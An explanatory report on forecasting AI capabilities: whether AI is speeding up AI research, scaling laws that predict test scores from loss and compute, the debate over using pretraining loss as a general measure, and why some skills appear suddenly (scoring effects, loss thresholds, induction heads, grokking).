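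This reading explains why the industry as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did, and it fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. But evaluators who saw the confidential data still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning caused a single change, Anthropic's slope should stay near 29 points a year or fall back as the method matures. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the slope should keep rising, and OpenAI, whose researchers also use AI heavily, should show a second break in capability. OpenAI's loss did bend in 2026, but gw's backlog could explain that without AI's help.

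### From a doubled pace to researchers working ten times faster

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than two. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to supply the entire speed-up. Let s be the overall speed-up, g_C the growth rate of compute and g_A the earlier growth rate of efficiency. Algorithmic progress must then speed up by

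k = s + (s − 1) × g_C / g_A.

For a doubling, k is 3 if efficiency and compute used to grow equally fast, and 2.5 if efficiency grew twice as fast as compute. Cotra also gets a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments, so algorithmic progress speeds up by less than their work does. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that progress is proportional to the square root of each (a Cobb-Douglas function). Speeding up progress by a factor of k with labour alone then takes k² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times as much for a factor of 2 to 3.

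The last step adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary boost after several months is about tenfold, but calls this figure very uncertain.

The table shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. It leaves out the adjustment for harder ideas and assumes that compute and efficiency used to grow equally fast. Algorithmic progress is proportional to labour raised to the exponent, so an exponent of 0.5 is Cotra's square root.

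| Overall speed-up | Labour boost if the exponent is 0.7 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (METR, all developers) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 2 (METR, overall judgement) | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| 3 (high end of that judgement) | 10 | 25 | 214 |

A tenfold boost means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. A staff ten times as large would get much less done, because people have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold boost as one that would leave a company indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but a technical staff that worked four hours for every hour that passed. According to the post, Anthropic's systems were very unlikely to be giving even that much.

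Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff estimated their own boost at about twelvefold, surprisingly close to tenfold. This is weak support, because the estimate comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, which METR gave little weight. People can also easily mistake faster coding for faster research. The table can also be read in reverse, so anyone who finds a tenfold boost unbelievable has a reason to think that the overall speed-up is below two, that AI caused less of it, or that labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

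### Which links in the feedback loop have support

A faster pace today does not show that progress will keep accelerating. It will do so only if better AI increases research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each ten-point gain on an index needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before. If each gain also doubles the effort available, the pace rises by a third with every step. If each gain adds only 20% to the effort, the pace falls by a fifth with every step.

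Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits this loop into links and considers what METR's findings add to each. Davidson's view has changed most on the first link, from higher capability to more research labour, because about two years' worth of index gains seems to have produced far more labour than expected. But this conclusion depends on the labour estimates, so it relies on much the same reasoning as Cotra's.

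Next, the extra labour has to become extra research effort, even though the supply of compute for experiments has not grown any faster. A doubled pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that additional labour barely helps. Davidson first wrote that the findings ruled out strong versions of this view, but softened the claim within a week. More moderate views remain untested, including the view that compute limits the pace to several times today's. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so no amount of labour could find them on small ones. METR reported no evidence of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

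The last link in the feedback loop is from research effort to higher capability. Davidson raises the estimate for this link a little, because METR thinks some of the recent progress came from sources other than AI labour. People who doubt that AI supplied much labour should raise it more, since something must have produced the faster progress, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. This may have happened. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them named it as the biggest factor.

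Davidson concludes that an accelerating loop has become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". That seems fair. The doubled pace supports the first link fairly well, though there is little public evidence, and nobody has yet pushed the pace far enough to show where compute limits will begin to constrain it.

### What a feedback loop does to a forecast

When progress feeds on itself, a straight line fails in the direction that matters for safety, because it puts the crossing too late. Suppose an index now rises by 30 points a year, close to Anthropic's recent slope, and that the pace doubles with every 30 points gained. The time needed to gain x points, in years, is then

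t = (1 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−x / 30)).

| Months from now | Gain on the straight line | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 31.8 |
| 12 | 30.0 | 51.1 |

For the first six months, the two paths differ by less than the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch's index, for example, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The difference becomes clear at around nine months.

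Suppose a threshold lies 60 points away. The straight line predicts a crossing in 24 months, but with feedback it comes in 13. A forecaster who refits the line at month six sees an average pace of 37 points a year and expects the crossing at month 20, which is still seven months too late. By the time the acceleration is unmistakable, only four months remain for building safeguards.

If limited compute kept the pace from ever rising above twice its present level, the crossing would move only from month 13 to month 15. The limit would matter far more for distant thresholds, because without it the formula gives an infinite score after about 17 months. The assumptions must therefore fail before then. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress reaches superintelligence within a year deserves the same caution. It is a good reason to prepare early but a weak basis for predicting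 when superintelligence will arrive.

### What data would settle the dispute

Data from more models will help, provided that the rival forecasters write down their predictions first. Given Anthropic's slope of 29 points a year, nostalgebraist's explanation implies a gain of about 29 points or less by late 2027, while the feedback example implies a gain of more than 45. Scores on saturated tests could make even this difference hard to see. As dprkay points out, benchmark makers also respond to what models can do, which might push the index towards a straight line whatever the real pace.

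To check OpenAI's bend in loss, an outside group could measure the loss of old and new models on several private text collections, per character instead of per token. That would remove the tokenizer problem and show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI's own code. OpenAI could also publish the date and compute of each pretraining run. If the new models lie on the old curve once the forecaster accounts for compute, the bend came from a delayed scale-up. If they lie well below it, better methods or data caused much of the bend.

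The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is harder to establish, because index scores alone cannot separate the effects of AI labour from those of hiring, experimental compute or a single improvement in training. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would help, as would yearly figures for research staff and experimental compute. A developer could also measure the labour boost directly by randomly assigning research projects to teams with its newest model or teams limited to a year-old one. The projects would have to run from idea to tested result, because a trial of coding alone would miss the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

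## Predicting test scores from training loss and compute

A trend over time can predict when some model will reach a given score, but a developer about to start a training run wants to know what that particular model will score. The developer knows how much compute the run will use and can train much smaller models first. If the small models' results follow a regular curve, the developer can extend the curve to predict the large model's score before paying for the run.

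### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Test scores alone usually give a poor curve, because small models score near zero or near chance on most tests worth predicting. Loss differs measurably even between tiny models. The usual method therefore has two steps, and the first fits

L = E + A × C^(−a)

to the small runs, where L is loss and C is compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and a sets how quickly it falls. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

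ln(L − E) = ln A − a × ln C,

which is a straight line, so a bad fit is easy to see on a chart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that different experimental conditions can give different slopes. It treats the formula as a local description of the data, not a universal law.

The second step fits an S-shaped curve to the small models' test scores:

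accuracy = c + (1 − c) × logistic(k × (L₀ − L)).

Here c is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between c and a perfect score, and k is the steepness of the curve. To predict the large model's accuracy, the developer uses the first formula to calculate the model's loss from its planned compute, then puts that loss into the second formula.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses this procedure to compare ways of cleaning web pages for training. It fits both curves on models of up to about a billion parameters and predicts which dataset would be best for training a larger model. To keep noisy data from producing implausible curves, it restricts *a* to between 0.05 and 0.60 and requires the floor to be zero or more.

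The second step assumes that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task, and that the relationship is logistic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states both assumptions and argues that such curves are too rigid. Two models with the same average loss may make their errors on different kinds of text. The paper proposes a neural network that predicts a range for a model's future accuracy from the model's past test scores and the probabilities it gave to individual tokens. This drops both assumptions, but the network has to learn the relationship from earlier training runs, which may not resemble the next one.

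### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has trained models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations and plans a run with 10²⁴. Two curves fit the losses. With compute in units of 10²⁰ operations, the first has E = 0.60, A = 0.80 and a = 0.15, and the second has E = 0.70, A = 0.704 and a = 0.182. The test has open-ended answers, so c = 0. The other values are L₀ = 0.85 and k = 25.

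| Training compute | Loss, floor of 0.60 | Loss, floor of 0.70 | Accuracy, floor of 0.60 | Accuracy, floor of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.400 | 1.404 | 0% | 0% |
| 10²¹ | 1.166 | 1.163 | 0% | 0% |
| 10²² | 1.001 | 1.004 | 2% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ (planned) | 0.801 | 0.832 | 77% | 61% |

The two curves differ by no more than 0.004 on any of the small runs, which could easily be noise. At 10²⁴ operations, their losses differ by 0.031, or about 4%, and the predicted accuracies differ by 16 points. In the middle of the S-curve the slope is k/4, so each 0.01 of loss changes accuracy by about six points. At a loss of around 1.0, the same 0.031 difference would change the predicted accuracy by only about one point.

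The steepness is also uncertain. If the test has 1,000 questions, the three small models get about 0, 0 and 22 right. An S-curve with k = 20 and L₀ = 0.812 fits these results, and so does one with k = 30 and L₀ = 0.875. For a loss of 0.801, the first curve predicts an accuracy of 56% and the second predicts 90%. A developer with a perfect forecast of the loss still would not know whether the model would pass an 80% threshold. A fourth run at 10²³ operations would help greatly to show which curve is right, because the first predicts a score of 19% for it and the second predicts 43%. But it would use a tenth as much compute as the run being forecast.

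### Variants of the method

Forecasters can reduce these errors with a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size that share the planned model's recipe. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version that uses roughly 1% of the planned model's compute and replaces loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to the test. This makes the second step less uncertain, because a model's loss on correct biology answers indicates its biology score better than its loss on general text does.

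Another option is to skip loss and fit accuracy to compute directly. A simple formula is

−ln(accuracy) = B × C^(−β).

If models score 20% at 10²¹ operations and 40% at 10²², the negative natural log of the score falls from 1.61 to 0.92. If it keeps falling by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in compute, models will score 59% at 10²³ and 74% at 10²⁴. In experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, direct fits extrapolated better than the two-step procedure, because the errors of two fits compound. But a direct fit needs a task on which small models already score above chance, so it can't forecast the skills that worry safety teams most, which current models may not show at all.

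*Forecasting Downstream Performance* instead looks for better stand-ins than loss and compute. It extrapolates within a single training run, using versions of the model saved during the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million. In one example, a power law fitted to a stand-in tracked the target with a typical error of 0.01. This is encouraging, but the extrapolation covers only an 18-fold increase in compute, while the planned run discussed earlier used 100 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs.

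A forecaster outside the big companies usually cannot train a ladder of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing public models instead. They reduced the models' scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying abilities. Within each family of models, these abilities rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, although some families gained more ability from the same compute than others. They then used an S-curve to relate the abilities to scores on harder tests. This let them predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks. The method avoids the expense of training new models, but it requires the new model's underlying abilities, which a forecaster has to guess if the model does not exist yet.

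Models vary so much in quality that an average curve through their scores is a poor guide to the best model that a given amount of compute could produce. Some forecasters therefore fit the upper boundary of the scores. To find the line that 95% of models fall below, they weight each point above the line 19 times as heavily as a point the same distance below it. This suits safety work, where the strongest model matters more than the typical one. However, the boundary depends on a few extreme scores, and it moves up whenever developers improve their post-training methods.

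### How often the predictions hold

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, it registered predictions of the model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training ended. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, much like the direct formula above, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also required every small model to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, because zero has no logarithm. The forecast therefore showed how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally.

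In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how test scores change with scale and found that only 39% of cases closely followed a simple, regular trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the pattern. A forecasting method's published success on one test is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

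Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute the difficulty to these tests counting only the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. It scores a point if the three wrong options get 20% each, but nothing if one of them gets 45%. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, and the usual loss curve contains no information about them.

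The link between loss and accuracy is more reliable within a single research programme. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike on downstream tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data, as long as they shared a text corpus, tokenizer and architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. On every task, all the runs fell on a single monotonic curve when plotted against loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

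But *Forecasting Downstream Performance* also cites 2023 experiments in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on later tasks. The results are compatible if a curve of accuracy against loss applies only to models trained with the same recipe. A developer who keeps the recipe fixed can probably trust the curve for moderate extrapolation, but an outsider who fits a curve to models from several companies has much less reason to trust it.

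### Pachocki's case for loss as a general measure

Pachocki proposes that developers use loss as a common measure for comparing their models and informing shared safety standards, as well as for predicting a single model's scores. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the debate, lists the advantages Pachocki sees. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. It could provide warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may bring its own risks.

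The last two advantages are the most valuable to a forecaster. A test for a dangerous skill can only detect what its designers thought of, and it usually requires a finished model. If loss reliably indicated general ability, a developer who saw it fall unusually far would know to test widely before going further.

Decent evidence links lower loss to greater general ability. In earlier comparisons of public models with different sizes, tokenizers and training data, average benchmark scores had a correlation of about −0.95 with the number of bits a model needed to encode text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that OpenAI's published losses match the models' perceived real-world performance well. Raschka would like to see those losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI published them only by date, so outsiders cannot carry out even the first step of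 the two-step method on its models.

### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development. The most important drawback for forecasting is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports several cases from Kaplan's charts, including the gap between GPT-4o's and o3's scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI.

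| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company. Among the OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin, yet o1 and o3 score higher on Anthropic's capability index. A forecaster who went by loss would have expected GPT-4.5 to reach a threshold first. Epoch AI's public version of the index puts the four models in the same order, with o3 at 147 and GPT-4.5 at 138.

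The gap widens over longer periods. GPT-5.5 has a loss close to GPT-4.5's, but it came out 14 months later and scores 159 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 21 points is about a year and a half of progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their losses look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers never use the raw pretrained model. According to 机器之心, a developer might change how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal, without harming the finished product. Such changes are mainly a problem for rules that would limit loss. But a developer might also make them for good technical reasons, and a curve fitted to earlier models would then predict the wrong ability from the new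 loss.

Despite these objections, forecasters may still be able to predict ability from loss if they also account for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately. With the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and the pattern became more regular as that amount grew. Loss predicted scores less accurately before reinforcement learning began. For models with 20 million parameters, loss also predicted the ceiling that performance would approach with more reinforcement learning, though no other size had enough data to estimate this ceiling. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result suggests how Pachocki and Kaplan can both be right. Lower loss makes reinforcement learning more productive, and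 a developer can still gain much more ability by doing more of it on the same pretrained model.

Anthropic's 2026 models allow a rough check at commercial scale. 机器之心 reports loss and AECI for four released models, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, AECI 169.9) to Fable 5.2 (0.237, 179.4). A straight line through them rises about 6.5 AECI points for every 0.01 drop in loss. The table compares the line's predictions with the scores of three unreleased Anthropic models.

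| Internal model | Loss | Predicted AECI | Actual AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

The predictions are all too high, by two to four points. This is fairly accurate for such a crude method, especially since the last two losses lie outside the range of the fitted data. It is an easy test, though, because it covers one company over a few months and anyone making the predictions now already knows the scores. The same method would have failed badly on the three Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and 2025, whose scores rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss. The relationship between the two measures also changes over time. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026, but the capability indices showed no matching acceleration.

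### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

If ability depends on both loss and later training, a forecaster needs to know how much the second part adds each year. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample consists of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all the models' training data, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

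ECI = u − v × loss + w × date,

where ECI is the model's score on Epoch AI's index and u, v and w are constants. The date stands in for everything that improves outside pretraining, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate of w is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have the same loss but were released a year apart, the newer one should score about seven points higher. The scores of the best open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year overall. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as those of the best models (interval 35% to 75%).

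The difference can change a forecast considerably. If a threshold is 20 points away, open-weight models would reach it in a year and a half at the frontier's pace. If loss stopped falling, a forecaster who took loss as a complete measure of ability would expect them never to reach it, but by Ivanov's estimate they would still reach it in 2.9 years.

Toby Ord had objected to OpenAI's figures because OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones. Ivanov repeated the calculation with web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the result barely changed. This makes it less likely that the choice of code explains the general pattern, though it does not show that OpenAI's own small dataset was sound.

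Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The sample has only nineteen models, and restricting it to a single developer changed the result more, although 52% stayed within the error bars. The date is also a crude stand-in. If developers could no longer lower the loss, they would probably spend more on reinforcement learning, and w could rise. Or they might run out of ideas sooner without better pretrained models to build on. We can't tell which would happen using data from a period when pretraining and reinforcement learning were both improving.

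### Did anyone predict what each loss would bring?

Mowshowitz quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers' safety plans. When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, a developer that knows its next model will have a loss of 0.70 still knows very little about what it must prepare for.

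The claim is too strong if taken literally. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's scores on most HumanEval problems in advance, and the small runs used to forecast a model's loss can also be used to predict its test scores. Researchers who use ladders of small models regularly make similar predictions. In each case, the researchers could predict a model's score on a particular test at a particular point on the loss curve before that model existed.

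However, all these predictions concern tests that smaller models could already partly pass. Yudkowsky's point is about abilities that appear further along the curve, and the record supports it much better there. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A forecaster in 2023, with models at 0.99 and 0.91, could have extended the loss curve to 0.76 but had no scores on research mathematics to fit an S-curve to. Likewise, the developer in the invented example, with scores of 0%, 0% and 2% from three runs, could not tell whether the final score would be 56% or 90%. If all three runs had scored 0%, the developer could not even have told whether the skill would appear at the planned size.

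Post-training strengthens the objection. If o3 has an ability that GPT-4o lacks, and the two models have almost the same loss, then the ability does not appear at a single loss. At best, a forecaster could predict the loss at which an ability should appear for a given amount of reinforcement learning, and developers publish few figures that would help with this.

Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms, made with AI's help, could come as early as 2027. This prediction specifies a field and a year, which is more than Yudkowsky's objection allows for. But there is no agreed test for what counts as a burst, so supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

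OpenAI could test Yudkowsky's objection more fairly with its own unreleased models. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's November internal model and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Before training a model to reach 0.70, OpenAI could publish the planned amount of reinforcement learning and predicted scores on a set of tests, including some that its current models fail completely. Accurate predictions on tests that models already partly pass would only repeat the GPT-4 result. The objection would be much weaker if OpenAI also correctly predicted which of the failed tests the new model would pass.

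## Why some skills appear suddenly

Whether a developer can predict which failed tests its next model will pass depends on why models start to pass them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for sudden skills, which differ in how much a forecaster could measure in advance, from plenty to almost nothing.

### One score for many steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

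| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |

The per-step success rate rises by only nine percentage points, but the model goes from almost never finishing the task to finishing it more than half the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the reported jumps. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The skill seemed to appear suddenly when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but performance improved steadily with size when they counted the errors in the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that every model, even the smallest, gave completely correct answers more often than chance would predict.

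Schaeffer and colleagues next examined claimed jumps on BIG-Bench. Jumps appeared on only four of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of those four accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of these two gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps, by counting only the images that a network reproduced with an error below a chosen cutoff.

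If a skill appears suddenly because of how the task is scored, a forecaster can measure p, the chance of completing each step, in small models, extend its smooth curve and calculate the whole-task score. But small errors in p become large errors in that score. For a 50-step task, a predicted p of 0.98 gives a success rate of about 36%, but the actual rate would be about 22% if p were 0.97 and 60% if it were 0.99.

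The steps may also differ in reliability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. With a constant p of 0.99, that chance would have fallen below 50% only after 69 turns.

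One cause was the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors on later turns. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Models can also notice and correct a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. Forecasters therefore have to measure success on sequences of several lengths, because a forecast based on the success rate for a single step can be badly wrong in either direction.

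### Whether the whole-task score is the one that matters

The obvious reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often need the whole task done. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Likewise, an attack that fails at one essential step may hurt nobody, so the success rate on the whole attack is closer to what a capability threshold is meant to limit. That rate can rise suddenly even if every underlying skill improves smoothly.

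Wei agreed that a smooth partial-credit score would be very valuable if it could predict the strict score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. The GPT-4 forecast is a partial counterexample, though it covered only problems that much smaller models could sometimes solve. Wei also gave cases where partial credit does not remove the jump. For example, when models are asked to convert text to or from the phonetic alphabet, the trend in loss on the correct answers changes sharply at a certain model size.

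Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) notes that, in practice, we may not know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some earlier claims of emergence seem to be mirages, and they say that nothing in their paper rules out real ones.

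Their most useful advice for dangerous capabilities is to measure each step of a task separately. Specialists can often list the stages of a known laboratory procedure or cyberattack, and a tester can score a model on each one. This is much harder for a novel weapon, because nobody yet has a list of its stages.

### Skills that wait for a level of loss

Partial credit did not remove the jumps that Du and colleagues found. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them 12 tests. On eight, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were sets of exam questions and mathematical word problems, one of each in both languages. On these, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. Du and colleagues describe such a skill with the formula

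score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls.

They repeated the exam tests with two continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they show that this can happen without any knowledge of the answers. A model that puts all its confidence in one of four options at random has an average score of 1.5, and it can halve that to 0.75 by giving each option 25%. Before extending a smooth curve, a forecaster should therefore check that the models on it do better than an uninformed guess.

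Du and colleagues suspect that only harder tasks have thresholds. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain the thresholds on the exams, because scores on a reading test in the same format rose smoothly. The reading test supplies an article containing what the model needs, while the exams require broad knowledge.

A developer who knows η can work out roughly when the skill will appear, because loss follows a scaling law. In the earlier invented example, two loss curves fitted the same small training runs. If a skill's threshold is a loss of 0.85, one curve reaches it at 2.3 × 10²³ operations and the other at 4.9 × 10²³. These estimates differ by about a factor of two, but they would still give useful warning.

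A developer learns η only when some model crosses it, so the formula cannot predict when a skill will appear if no model has shown it yet. The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. They also caution that larger models may not have any new thresholds to cross.

### Watching a skill form inside a network

A loss threshold describes when a skill appears, but not why it doesn't appear earlier. To study why, researchers have looked inside networks, mostly small ones, during training.

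The best-known case in language models is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. Language models contain many attention heads, components that pick out earlier tokens and copy information from them. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" has just appeared again. Two heads then work together:

1. A head in one layer of the network has already stored, at each position, which token came just before. The position of "Dursley" therefore holds the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
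2. At the new "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a position that holds this information, and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" forward, which makes it more probable as the next word.

The later head cannot work without the earlier one. This may partly explain why the skill appears abruptly, since half of the mechanism brings little benefit.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. It measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how well the model uses what it has already read. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 units of loss to about 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same period. Unlike gains in most individual skills, the change was big enough to leave a visible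 bump in the overall loss curve.

One-layer models never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, because they have no later layer to use the information the first layer stores. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could both store and use this information, one-layer models gained the skill and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. In large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

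The change is abrupt within a training run, but it came after about the same amount of training text in models of very different sizes. A developer who had seen it in a small model could have predicted when it would happen in a large one. Nearly all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, though, so the timing might vary more between different companies' models.

Grokking is another way for a skill to appear late. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 is 7. The networks soon got the training sums right but failed on new ones. After a long period with no visible progress, they quickly learned to solve the new sums too.

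They worked out the finished network's method. It converts each number into an angle and uses trigonometry to turn addition into rotation around a circle. Training went through three phases:

1. The network memorised the answers to the training sums.
2. The general method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers, while scores on new sums stayed low.
3. Training removed the memorised answers, and scores on new sums jumped.

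*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which interfere badly with the general method until the third phase. Training penalises large parameters, so it removes the memorised answers in favour of the general method, which gets the same results more efficiently. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out this account. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on how networks work internally, the account correctly predicted that a network could also lose a general method it had learned.

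The general method grew steadily while the test score stayed flat, so a forecaster who measured that growth would have had warning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. They can't do this for a skill that no network has learned, though testers can sometimes find hidden progress in other ways.

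### A plateau without memorising

Sudden learning can also occur without the memorisation seen in grokking. This matters for language models, which rarely go over the same text often enough to memorise most of it. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found sudden learning in small networks that saw new examples at every step and so had nothing to gain from memorising. One task was to add each number in a list to the one before it and take the remainder after dividing by 17, so that 5, 9, 14 becomes 5, 14, 6.

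The networks soon learned the easy part, copying the first number. The loss then barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, and the networks often repeated the same output. During this plateau, the attention head was gradually learning to attend to the right pairs of numbers. Once it had largely learned this, the loss fell quickly.

Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention was the cause. Strengthening the correct attention links tenfold from the start shortened the plateau, and weakening them lengthened it. Giving a new network the attention settings of a trained one removed the plateau, but giving it the other trained parts made little difference. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, and they show that learning what to attend to was the bottleneck in this task.

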